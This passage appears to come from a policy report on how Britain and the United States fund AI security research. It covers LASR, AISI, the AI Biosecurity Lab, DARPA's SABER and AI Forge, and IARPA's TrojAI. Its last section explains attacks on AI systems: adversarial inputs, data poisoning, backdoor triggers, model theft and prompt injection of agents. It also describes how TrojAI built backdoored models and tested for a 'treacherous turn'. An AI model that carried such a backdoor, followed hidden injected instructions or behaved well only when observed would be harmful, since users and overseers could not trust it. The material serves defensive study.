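This time the organisers named the firms they chose. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* lists Mind Foundry, an Oxford spin-out that analyses sensor data for defence customers; Secure Agentics, which monitors AI agents and steps in when they misbehave; and Tikos Technologies, which examines the inner workings of models for weaknesses.

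Plexal justified the call partly by citing the danger of hidden backdoors in ready-made models. TrojAI studied this problem for years without finding a dependable way to remove a backdoor, and a start-up is unlikely to solve it in eight weeks. Making progress on tracing the origin of components is more realistic in that time. A firm can build a tool that records who trained a model and on what data, then checks that the file has not changed since. Such a tool would not reveal a backdoor planted by the original developer, but it would make later tampering much easier to notice.

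LASR now organises its research under the same three headings as its calls: supply chains, agents and infrastructure. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* uses "infrastructure" to mean the computers, networks and access controls that AI depends on. An intruder who gets into this layer could copy or alter a model, no matter how well its developers had trained it to resist attack.

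The LASR website also lists calls for 2026 under each heading. Those on agents and infrastructure opened on 21 January and closed at the beginning of March, while one on supply chains ran from 14 March to 16 July. These dates may be unreliable, because the supply-chain dates do not match those of the Cisco call that closed in January, and the site has contained unfinished text elsewhere.

### The "catalytic" model and the private money

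The government described LASR's funding as "catalytic". Public money would pay for the first researchers and programmes, and companies would then see enough value in the partnership to contribute to later work. The University of Oxford expected "substantial industry participation" to follow. If this works, the state gets more research than it pays for, and companies help choose problems that matter outside government.

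LASR began looking for sponsors within months, through an open call for interested organisations to get in touch by 31 March 2025. Cisco joined in May. In the speech announcing this, McFadden also promised LASR another £7 million for the next financial year, which brought the public money announced to about £15.2 million, nearly double the original sum.

The private total is unknown. McFadden did not say how much Cisco would pay, and neither did Cisco's *Strengthening AI Security*, which promised "global expertise in AI security". In its later post, Cisco mentioned strategic advice, support for innovation challenges and "investment alignment", a vague term. Much of its contribution may be staff time and access to equipment, which can be valuable to a small firm but do not fund doctoral students.

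Cisco and the government were still the only named sponsors when Plexal introduced the supply-chain firms in 2026. Other companies may have contributed without publicity, but on the public evidence the model has attracted one large partner and an unknown amount of private money, while the government has nearly doubled its own commitment. Some public money also goes to industry, since the programmes help small firms develop products they hope to sell.

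Cisco might have spent the same money on agent security anyway, so its total contribution would not show whether the model worked. A better test would be whether Cisco paid for research it would not have done alone, such as work on a weakness that affects its competitors' products as much as its own. LASR could make this easier to judge by publishing each sponsor's cash separately from its help in kind and naming the projects the cash supported.

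It is also unclear how central LASR remains to government plans. At the same conference a year later, the security minister Dan Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience and praised AISI's testing of frontier models, but did not mention LASR (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). One speech is weak evidence, especially as ministers usually prefer to announce new things, but there is no public sign of a further award to match the £7 million.

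### What LASR has published

LASR's programmes are much more visible to the public than its research. In early 2026, the LASR home page had a "latest findings" heading with no papers under it, and placeholder Latin where descriptions of doctoral posts should have been. Its news page had one item, about the second Cisco call. Plexal has since archived LASR Connect, an online community for people working on AI security, according to Plexal's *LASR Programme Portal*.

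The researchers may have produced work that the website does not show. Academics often publish under their university's name, and a paper may mention LASR only in its acknowledgements. GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity* describes one piece of work on LASR's themes, a draft measure that countries can use to assess their readiness for AI-related cyber threats. The centre credits the UK government as its partner but does not name LASR, so even this work is hard to attribute to the laboratory.

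Secrecy explains part of the gap. In December 2024 an MP asked what part industry investment would play in developing "autonomous cyber tooling" at the laboratory. Doughty did not say whether LASR would build such tools, but said that most of its work would be classified. This is hard to reconcile with the activities the partners describe, since universities normally publish doctoral theses and start-ups need to advertise their products. Most of LASR may be out of sight in government, or Doughty's forecast, made when the laboratory was weeks old, may have been wrong. Outsiders cannot find out which, so they cannot tell what the £15.2 million has bought.

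### National security and commercial advantage

LASR exists to strengthen national security and defence "while supporting commercial advantage", according to its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. The partners see little conflict between these aims. Plexal argues that companies and public bodies will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, so better security leads to growth. LASR adds that government and companies can work together on "dual-use" tools, which serve both civil and military customers.

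The argument holds for many of LASR's subjects. A bank and a defence ministry may download the same open model, and both would benefit from a tool that shows whether somebody has altered it. If the tool sells well abroad, its maker can afford to keep improving it, and the ministry need not pay the whole cost.

It holds less well when a discovery is more valuable if kept secret. Suppose a LASR researcher finds a way to hide a backdoor from every existing scanner. A start-up would want to sell a better scanner as soon as possible, and Cisco would want to protect its customers around the world. GCHQ might ask for time to check government systems first. Because it also collects foreign intelligence, it could have a reason to keep the method secret for longer. LASR says its partnerships have "agreed safeguards", and the partners promised at the outset to commercialise research only "where appropriate",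 but neither phrase specifies who would decide.

The two aims also have different timetables. Plexal picked its supply-chain firms because they could offer practical solutions soon, which is sensible for an eight-week programme but favours products that are nearly ready. LASR leaves slower research to Oxford, the Turing and Queen's. This division avoids some arguments, provided that the firms learn of the academics' findings and tell them about their own problems. The partners have not yet given a public example of either.

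Jarvis distinguished more sharply between the two markets in his 2026 speech. He called the AI companies' new defensive tools "highly valuable" for the wider economy, but said that Britain could not protect its most critical networks just by buying products off the shelf. He wanted the frontier AI companies to develop national defences with the government. If he is right, a tool from one of LASR's programmes could be good enough for a bank but not for the electricity grid, which might need something that no start-up has a commercial reason to build.

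## Paying for the research

If no start-up has a commercial reason to build what the electricity grid needs, the state has to pay for it. The budget it chooses then affects which questions researchers work on, how long they have and how much outsiders can find out about the work.

### Where the money comes from

The Integrated Security Fund, which made LASR's first award, exists to deal with threats to Britain, so researchers who want its money have to tie their work to a threat that ministers recognise. Such a fund can act quickly but is less suited to training. McFadden promised LASR's next £7 million for a single financial year, but a doctoral student needs three or four years of support.

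Science budgets are larger and support longer projects. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that runs the research councils, has earmarked £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, according to The London Weekly. That is about £400 million a year, roughly 26 times all the public money announced for LASR. But security projects have to compete for it with work on cancer detection, public services and clean energy, which the same strategy covers. The funding suits a mathematician who wants five years to work out why some backdoors survive retraining, but not an official who needs an answer by the spring.

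Defence research funding normally starts with a military need. Dstl can pay for trials of a detector on an army drone, which few research councils would see as their job. A method that would help banks as much as soldiers is harder to fund, because each ministry can reasonably expect another to pay.

The Single Intelligence Account funds Britain's intelligence agencies. The government publishes the account's total but not how much of it goes on AI research. It presumably pays the salaries of GCHQ staff who work with LASR, in which case the laboratory costs more than the £15.2 million announced for it. Secret funding can pay for work on real attacks, but outsiders cannot compare the cost with the results.

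Company contributions tend to follow company interests, as when Cisco's programme with LASR took up a topic from Cisco's research on AI agents. Companies also often give equipment, staff time or free use of their products, all of which are hard to value.

### The British sums

Rishi Sunak's government set aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged the institute £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Her successor, John Healey, added £120 million in October 2026 as part of a larger package that HM Treasury announced four days before the Budget. On Budget day Healey also announced money for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities, and a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls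 (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*, City AM).

| Recipient | Sum | Announced | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce that became AISI | £100m | April 2023 | Not stated | Sunak government |
| Alan Turing Institute, core grant | £100m | 2024 | Five years | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council |
| LASR, first award | £8.22m | November 2024 | Not stated | Plexal, rounded to £8.2m |
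| LASR, second award | £7m | May 2025 | One financial year | McFadden's CyberUK speech |
| AISI | £240m | June 2025 | Spending Review period, from 2026–27 | Pinsent Masons |
| AISI, additional | £120m | October 2026 | Not stated | HM Treasury |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | October 2026 | Not stated | HM Treasury |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | October 2026 | Not stated | HM Treasury |
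| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | October 2026 | Not stated | HM Treasury |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | October 2026 | Not stated | Koopman |
| Cyber security of public services | £24m | October 2026 | Not stated | Koopman |

LASR is the programme devoted to protecting AI systems from attackers, but it has far less funding than the others. Its two awards total about an eighth of AISI's latest increase.

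### Reconciling £415 million with £500 million

The four security items in the Treasury's October announcement add up to £415 million. A month later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office gave a higher figure in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), saying the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

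The two Budget-day items bring the total to £479 million. The other £21 million has no public explanation and may be rounding. Two years of a £10 million-a-year study of AI and jobs, also in the Treasury's package, would account for £20 million of it, but Burnham's office did not list that study among the purposes of the funding.

Biosecurity is not among them either, and without its £165 million the total falls to £314 million. The £500 million therefore almost certainly includes biosecurity, even though the description doesn't mention it. Burnham's office also said the new money came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but Reeves pledged £240 million to AISI alone. The two figures may cover different things, or the government may have revised one of them.

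Press reports gave even higher totals. Before the Budget, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) put the whole package at over £600 million. Afterwards, Koopman put it at over £700 million. The package includes industrial policy, such as £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The £130 million for cyber defence in Stan's headline is the combined funding for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre.

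Not all of the £415 million is for research. The items closest to research are £120 million for AISI, £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £25 million for the Cyber Shield's challenge fund. These total £245 million, and the Treasury has reserved none of that for defending AI systems against attack.

### Years and double counting

The Treasury's announcement gives the jobs study's funding "per year" but gives no period for the security items, so those are probably totals for several years. AISI's additional £120 million would be a very large increase if the institute spent it in one year, but over three years it would be a more ordinary £40 million a year. Funding for later years is uncertain because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules another spending review for 2027.

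The £240 million pledged for AISI works out at between £60 million and £80 million a year, because the 2025 review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four. AISI had already given its budget as £66 million a year, so most of the pledge probably kept the institute going at its existing size. The review's £2 billion for AI covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, and so averages £500 million a year.

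The other common mistake is to count money twice. The Biosecurity Lab's £100 million is part of the £165 million for biosecurity, but two departments announced it on the same day, so it is easy to add the figures together. The government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* update lists nearly £4 billion of UKRI funding for "frontier technologies" until 2029/30. These include AI, so UKRI's £1.6 billion is probably part of the £4 billion. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million programme of AISI grants, which presumably also came out of money the institute already had.

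Words such as "additional" and "another" suggest new money. The safest check is to compare the new total with the recipient's previous budget.

### Credits as funding: the AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

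*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the companies are not giving cash. Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) described the lab as receiving "funding" from the government and both companies, which is easy to misread as cash from all three.

A model credit works like a voucher. When a lab's researchers use a company's model, the company deducts the price from the lab's balance instead of sending a bill. The lab cannot use the balance to pay a virologist, buy a freezer or run a competitor's model. A credit may cost the company much less than its face value. If a company spent 40p on running its models for every pound it charged, £200 million in credits would cost it £80 million.

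The value of the credits to the lab depends on how much cash they save. Suppose the whole £200 million comes as credits and the lab employs 100 researchers for five years. Each researcher could then use £400,000 worth of AI a year. If the lab would otherwise have bought only £100,000 worth a year for each of them, the credits save it £50 million. The other £150 million in credits may still be useful, since researchers could try things they would never have paid for, but it is not equivalent to £150 million in cash. If the company set an early expiry date, the credits would be worth even less.

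The gifts also raise a question about independence. The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, but two of its main backers make models that could help somebody design a biological weapon. If the lab's researchers found that an OpenAI model gave unusually good advice on making a virus more infectious, they would have to report a serious fault in a product their own projects relied on. They could feel pressure not to report it even if the company never threatened them.

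The lab's first tasks limit this risk. They concern outbreaks and medicines, and a better way to spot a new virus does not embarrass an AI company. Testing models for dangerous abilities is mainly AISI's job. Public money can also keep the staff employed if a company withdraws, and because the lab has two suppliers, it could turn to the other one.

The lab's work with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, presents a less obvious conflict. The Cabinet Office expects the lab to help inform the regulation of medicines designed with AI. The lab's partners include Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British firm with its own AI models for biology, and such firms may have a direct interest in how strict those rules are. The lab is to have a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, but the government has not yet said who they will be or what they can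 veto.

The government could deal with much of this through contracts that let the lab publish unfavourable findings without a company's consent and prevent a company from cutting off access mid-project. The lab could also set aside some cash to buy other firms' models, so that its choice of tools does not depend on who gave it credits. The announcement mentions no such terms.

### What American budgets reveal

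DARPA's $4.322 billion for 2026 and the larger sum requested for 2027 cover all the agency's work, from biology to hypersonic weapons, so neither total is comparable to LASR's £15.2 million. DARPA's AI security projects also share broad budget lines with other computing research, so those lines don't show how much the agency spends on AI security alone.

CAISI gets its money from the research account of its parent, NIST. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million to set up the institute that became CAISI. AISI's £66 million a year was several times as much. The two bodies may differ less in what they can do than in their funding, because CAISI can draw on NIST's existing laboratories and staff.

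IARPA's budget is secret. The United States publishes a total for its National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion in 2024, but not how much each agency receives. Some contract values become public, for example when the army signs a contract on IARPA's behalf, but they exclude the agency's staff costs and often the cost of independent testing. Outsiders therefore cannot work out TrojAI's full cost, or whether DARPA could have done the same work for less. They also cannot tell whether the job cuts at ODNI, IARPA's parent body, have reduced spending on AI research.

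### What £8.22 million buys

AISI's 2025 grant programme offered up to £200,000 a project. LASR's first £8.22 million would pay for 41 projects at £200,000 each, or 164 at £50,000 each, if none of it were spent on students, computing or staff.

LASR has not published a breakdown of its spending, but a rough budget can start from its ten doctoral students at Oxford and nine researchers at the Turing. The unit costs below are assumptions, as are the five-person office and the two-year period used for everything except the students.

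| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 10 × £40,000 × 4 years | £1.60m |
| Researchers | 9 × £120,000 × 2 years | £2.16m |
| Computing | £500,000 × 2 years | £1.00m |
| Programme office | 5 × £80,000 × 2 years | £0.80m |
| Left for projects | £8.22m − £5.56m | £2.66m |

The remaining £2.66 million would pay for 13 projects at £200,000 or 53 at £50,000, about a third of the first estimate. Computing is the easiest cost to reduce. Part of the £2 billion in the 2025 Spending Review is for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national computing service for researchers. A LASR team that won time on it could spend less of its own money. Staff costs are harder to cut because people are needed to write the contracts and check the results.

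The size of the grants matters as much as the number. If a researcher costs £120,000 a year with overheads, £200,000 pays for one person for 20 months, long enough to develop a method and test it properly. A £50,000 grant pays for five months, in which a good researcher can find out whether an idea for detecting tampered models has promise, but probably cannot show that it works against an attacker who knows about it. A programme with £2.66 million might therefore spend £1 million on twenty small grants, then use the rest to give the best eight teams £200,000 each.

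## Turning security needs into research projects

A team with £200,000 to spend on detecting tampered models still needs someone in government to explain, without revealing secrets, what kind of tampering matters.

Suppose an intelligence report warns the defence ministry that a hostile state can plant backdoors in one family of open models, and the ministry's intrusion detector uses a model from that family. If the ministry published this, the hostile state would learn that someone had discovered its method, and other attackers would learn what software the ministry uses. Officials therefore remove the source, the model family and the system, leaving a question that any computer scientist could have asked. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for research on AI security, includes one such question, which is whether researchers can detect interference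 with a model from its behaviour alone.

This protects the secret but can send the research in the wrong direction. The winning team might build a detector for image models when the ministry's system reads network traffic. Releasing details in stages can reduce this risk. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited teams to attack AI-driven ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises, and named the likely sensors. Eligible American organisations could then request a guide to which information was secret. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that they would learn about the vehicles' AI infrastructure only if selected.

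IARPA mostly keeps its research unclassified. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Success and Failure*, the work generally becomes classified when an intelligence agency adopts it.

### Who sets the agenda

An IARPA programme starts with a long-term need in one or more intelligence agencies. Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* reports that the requesting agency gives advice before the programme begins, sends people to its advisory team and plans how to use a successful result. The agency can also influence the programme's targets. This makes researchers less likely to solve a problem nobody has, but it may be harder to find a sponsor for a problem that belongs to no single agency.

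Britain has also asked researchers for advice. The Alan Turing Institute's *Call for proposals* invited academics and companies to help write a report on weaknesses in machine learning models used in defence. The report was meant to help the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research programme choose its priorities. Outside experts may know of attacks that officials have missed, but they also have a reason to recommend the subjects they work on.

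The United States consulted AI companies for AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed with CAISI. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges that resulted from this process. They cover understanding why models behave as they do, keeping them under control and defending them from attack. The organisers plan to update the list every six months.

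Each challenge has an open "driving question", such as how to build systems that withstand poisoned data and backdoors when nobody can vouch for the whole training set. An enemy learns little from such a broad question, but the question can still rest on a decision already made. One challenge concerns continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps learning from new data, so an attacker can keep feeding it poisoned data. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who suspects that armies should stick to periodic retraining would find it hard to write a proposal for this challenge, though the research could save the Pentagon from a serious mistake.

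### The Turing Institute's call of August 2024

The Turing Institute's call was part of a multi-year programme with government agencies, and came three months before LASR's launch. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 a project for three to six months' work on five topics:

- **Model security:** whether a model's structure makes it easier to attack, and how to detect interference.
- **Data security:** how to protect private training data and recognise synthetic data.
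- **Learning security:** how training affects a model's weaknesses, and whether developers can build safeguards into the training itself.
- **AI and cyber security:** practical problems, such as protecting compressed models on phones and industrial sensors, or reconstructing a model's "family tree".
- **Evaluations and safeguards:** how to test frontier models for hacking skill, and whether the results still hold after somebody has modified the model.

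The institute wanted a theorist to lead each project because it thought analytical solutions had more strategic value than experimental results. This is a reasonable preference, since a proof about a whole class of models could outlast an experiment on one model, which may be out of date within a year. But theorists often have to simplify a model heavily to prove anything about it, and six months is a short time to prove something new. The requirement also suits the last topic poorly, because much of it calls for experiments, such as fine-tuning open models to see whether they become better at hacking.

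The institute also encouraged teams to report dead ends, which academics rarely publish. A negative result could stop an agency from paying for the same failed idea twice. But the scoring gave applicants little reason to propose risky projects. A panel marked proposals on quality, viability, significance, use of resources and expertise. All five criteria counted equally, with a minimum score for significance, and none specifically rewarded a project that might teach something useful by failing.

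The institute gave threats from AI second priority in the first year. It explained that much of the work on AI-driven cyber-attacks was speculative and could be sensitive, and suggested exercises to imagine future threats instead. This was sensible for a call that required no security clearance, since a paper on making an open model better at hacking could help attackers. The institute still covered the subject in its topic on evaluations, which included the danger from specialised AI hacking tools as well as the fine-tuning experiments.

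Only British universities and research institutes could apply. The funding institute paid their full economic cost, which includes overheads, whereas the research councils normally pay 80% of it. Each university had to confirm that it already employed the researchers, so it could not use the money to recruit a specialist.

The Alan Turing Institute opened the call on 21 August and closed it at 3 p.m. on 2 September. With a bank holiday in between, applicants had eight working days to find collaborators, write a proposal and get a letter from their university accepting the institute's terms. The institute planned to announce the results on 16 September. A six-month project had to start by 1 October, and the institute could withdraw its offer if the university had not signed the agreement ten working days earlier, on 17 September, the day after the results. Universities had already accepted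 the terms, which would have helped, and shorter projects could start later. The schedule was probably tight because of the budget, since all the work had to finish by 31 March, just before the government's new financial year.

The institute expected monthly technical meetings, a progress report after two months, and a final report with any code and a presentation. A technical partner from the programme would attend the opening and closing meetings. Teams needed approval to publish, which the institute promised not to withhold unreasonably. They could propose an extension to March 2026, but funding for it was not guaranteed. Even with an extension, a team whose method failed in February would have had only a few weeks to investigate.

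### How DARPA designed SABER

The duties of IARPA's limited-term programme managers include setting goals, designing tests and milestones, and managing the money, according to the agency's *A Day in the Life of a PM*.

A DARPA manager first has to answer eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The questions, listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, cover the aim in plain language, the limits of current practice, what is new, who would benefit, the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams" used to check for success.

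SABER's aim is to find out how badly an attacker could disrupt AI-driven military vehicles. Researchers had mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could often see inside the model. On a battlefield, an attacker might have to get a printed pattern in front of a moving camera in poor light, or break into the system that retrains the model. Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, proposed a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, which would combine physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare (Bastian, 2025). SABER's tests consist of eight experiments of about a week each, four on a ground vehicle and four on a drone.

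Research teams develop the attacks, and one further team combines them into a toolkit. Other organisations supply the vehicles. A government team carries out the attacks and scores them with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add to one. In each exercise, DARPA wants effectiveness to rise 10% above its starting level after three months, 20% after six and 40% after nine.

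A red team can meet a target like this without slowing the vehicle any further. Suppose the weights are equal, and that in the first experiment the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed (P = 0.8), with T at 0.6 and C at 0.7. The weighted sum is 0.7, so effectiveness is about 1.43. To raise it by 40%, the red team must bring the sum down to 0.5. It could do so by cutting the vehicle's speed to 20% of normal, which comes close to stopping it. It could also get the same score by making the attack faster and cheaper, with T at 0.3 and C at 0.4, while the vehicle still keeps 80% of its speed.

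DARPA has reasons to count time and cost, since an enemy can repeat a cheap attack many times. DARPA can also change the weights to suit each exercise. But anyone judging SABER will need to see the three figures separately and know how hard the government team tried in the first experiment, because a weak first result makes a 40% improvement easy.

SABER's testing is also less independent than TrojAI's, in which no performer evaluated its own work. DARPA told bidders that SABER's effectiveness score applies to the whole red team, including its government members, so the people measuring the attacks have an interest in the result.

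SABER took much longer to arrange than the Turing projects. DARPA extended the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June 2025. BAE Systems' contract dates from February 2026 (DARPA award notice, 2026), and Kitware, a software company, announced a second contract that May (Kitware, 2026).

| | Turing call | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Call published | 21 August 2024 | 12 March 2025 |
| Proposals due | 2 September 2024 | 3 June 2025 |
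| Outcome | Results due 16 September 2024 | BAE Systems contract, 1 February 2026 |
| Length of work | 3–6 months | 24 months |
| Money per project | £50,000–£200,000 | $3.9m (BAE Systems), $4m (Kitware) |
| Who could lead | UK universities and research institutes | US organisations able to handle secret material |
| Publication | With the institute's approval | With DARPA's approval |

The long timetable gave bidders time to form teams, but it also meant that DARPA had to set the research question early. In March 2025 DARPA excluded language models from SABER. The programme covers models that interpret data, such as those that recognise objects in a camera image, because the military expected to use these models widely in the near term. If SABER keeps to its 24 months, it will end in 2028.

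The US Army has already moved on to other kinds of AI. In August 2026 it was looking for AI agents to defend its networks through Project Griffin. An Army official worried that attackers would target the agents themselves (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). SABER may yield general lessons about testing, but it will not show how vulnerable those agents are.

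Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA manager, called Heilmeier's questions a "useful conversation starter" in The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*. None of them is directly about how fast a field is changing, so a manager planning an AI programme could add one about what would make the work obsolete and check the answer at each review.

### Choosing the form of funding

The Turing call and SABER both used research contracts, which specify what the team must deliver. Grants give researchers more freedom to pursue their own ideas. Prizes pay for results, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did for software that finds and repairs flaws. Short programmes for companies, such as LASR's, help them adapt a product.

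| Form | What it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Questions that researchers understand better than officials | The work drifts towards whatever makes a good paper |
| Research contract | A defined question that should end in a report or tool | The deadline leaves no time to recover from a wrong turn |
| Phased programme | Hard problems on which a tester can measure progress | Teams chase the target, or the question goes out of date |
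| Prize | Results that judges can compare fairly | Teams that cannot afford to lose stay away |
| Short company programme | Products that are nearly ready | Firms avoid problems that need new science |

DARPA reimburses BAE Systems' costs instead of paying a fixed price, on the grounds that the research is too uncertain to price in advance. With a fixed price, a company would bear any overrun, so it might choose safe methods or ask for more money at the start. Reimbursement moves this risk to the government, which then needs officials who can tell necessary expenses from wasteful ones. DARPA also requires contractors to have a suitable accounting system, which an established contractor is more likely to have than a start-up.

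IARPA's accelerator programmes use prototype agreements to speed up awards. A project can qualify if, for example, a company new to defence work plays a significant part or non-federal sources pay at least a third of the cost (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). The Army also moved quickly on Project Griffin, and by late October 2026 it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the work (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Fast awards suit a customer that wants help from firms with existing technology.

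Regular reviews let an agency stop a project that is going badly. In 2017 IARPA reviewed its projects every six months and spent about a quarter of its budget on testing and evaluation, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Leader Rethinks How to Get the Biggest Bang for Research Funds* (2017). A small programme would find that share hard to match. A quarter of LASR's first £8.22 million would be about £2 million, which is most of what the rough budget above left for projects. Small programmes could save money by sharing a test team.

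Reviewers also need to know what counts as success. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that agencies were taking up 70% of IARPA's results and that this was too high. He wanted 50%, because a higher rate suggested that IARPA was choosing easy problems. Congress was interested in the numbers of contracts, publications and transfers, which a manager can raise by avoiding risk. Technology can also be useful without meeting a programme's targets. In IARPA's podcast episode *Disbelief to Doubt*, a speaker described agencies adopting technology that had fallen short but was still far better than what they had.

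Some calls are open in theory, but only insiders can realistically answer them. A group that already worked with the Turing Institute would have found it much easier to bid within eight working days than a newcomer would. The institute's reading list included a literature review available only on request. SABER's bidders had more time, but needed at least three senior managers with secret-level clearance. DARPA did help newcomers by holding a day for potential bidders, answering about 100 questions publicly and giving written feedback on short outlines before teams wrote full proposals.

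AI Forge is trying to reach more universities while still moving quickly. The organisers advertised it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract within 30 days of selection. Projects last up to a year, and the first round capped them at $1.5 million. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, 129 institutions participate, and a council reviews five-page abstracts, invites some teams to a "Pitch Day", and then picks the winners.

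Each university may submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge. This keeps the number of abstracts manageable for the council, but it means each university must first choose among its own researchers' proposals. A young researcher with an unusual idea about backdoors may lose to a better-known colleague before anyone in government has seen the proposal.

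## Research on attacks against AI systems

Researchers have found ways to attack AI systems at every stage, from the collection of training data to daily use. The American programmes have concentrated on altered inputs and backdoors, and offer less protection against newer attacks on AI agents.

### The main attacks

An altered-input attack leaves the model alone and changes what it receives. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual changes that a human driver would see past, but that made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to ‘Trick’* describes a military equivalent, in which simple disguises make a targeting system mistake an enemy vehicle for a friendly one, or the reverse. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the small change that most increases the model's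 error:

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph of a tank, and y is the correct answer, "tank". The attacker's change is δ (delta), so x + δ is the altered photograph. The model is f, and θ (theta) is its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from y. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε (epsilon) is its limit. "Argmax" means the value of δ that makes the loss as large as possible, which is written δ*. For example, if a photograph's pixels have brightness values from 0 to 255, the attacker might change each one by at most 8, which most people would not notice. For a sticker on a tank, the limit would apply to the sticker's area instead.

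A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from. Large datasets are sometimes spread over many web domains, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy a lapsed domain and replace the files that developers still download from it. If a navy trained its ship-recognition software on a dataset poisoned this way, the software might regularly misidentify one class of warship.

Attackers often use poisoning to plant a backdoor, though they can also edit a model's parameters directly. In one TrojAI test, a model found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a coloured patch on it. An army drone with a similar backdoor would miss any vehicle that carried the attacker's chosen mark.

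Models can also leak their training data. By questioning a model, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was used in training, or even reconstruct some of the training data. If an intelligence agency trained a model on secret satellite images, the model's answers could reveal which sites the agency was watching.

A thief can steal a model by copying its parameters, or imitate it by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Researchers at the security firm Wiz gained access to customers' private models through weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On a battlefield, an enemy might copy the model from a captured drone and use the copy to search for inputs that deceive the rest of the fleet.

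The last attack targets AI agents, which read emails, files and web pages as they carry out a task. An attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Reese and colleagues cite the "Rules File Backdoor", in which invisible characters in a shared configuration file led coding assistants to write insecure programs. A military supply agent could follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's email and send fuel to the wrong depot.

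### How TrojAI built its test models

To test backdoor detectors, TrojAI's evaluators needed many models they knew to be clean or backdoored. They built 19,264, roughly half with backdoors, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They left out another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough. Accuracy mattered because a badly trained model that keeps misreading one road sign can look just like a backdoored one.

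In the early rounds, the evaluators pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and added a coloured polygon to some of the signs as the trigger. They mislabelled those images, which taught the model to misread the sign whenever the polygon appeared. They also put polygons on other kinds of sign but kept the correct labels, so the model had to learn a specific combination of sign and trigger. Later triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, or covered the whole image like an Instagram filter.

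The evaluators also trained simulated robots. One crossed a grid safely in normal conditions but walked into lava when it met the trigger. Another drove towards an obstacle, instead of avoiding it, whenever other moving objects flanked or followed it. The second case is closer to a real military threat, because an enemy can move vehicles around a robot without touching its software.

The team also tested whether a simulated agent would learn on its own to behave well while observed and badly afterwards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". No agent did so in the simple environments they used, although they could easily produce the behaviour by training for it.

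Language models were harder to prepare because their output could expose the trigger. One model completed the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" as soon as somebody typed "mercury". For a later round, the evaluators planted a subtler response, in which the model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product, often one it had made up to suit the question.

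### What the detectors had to do

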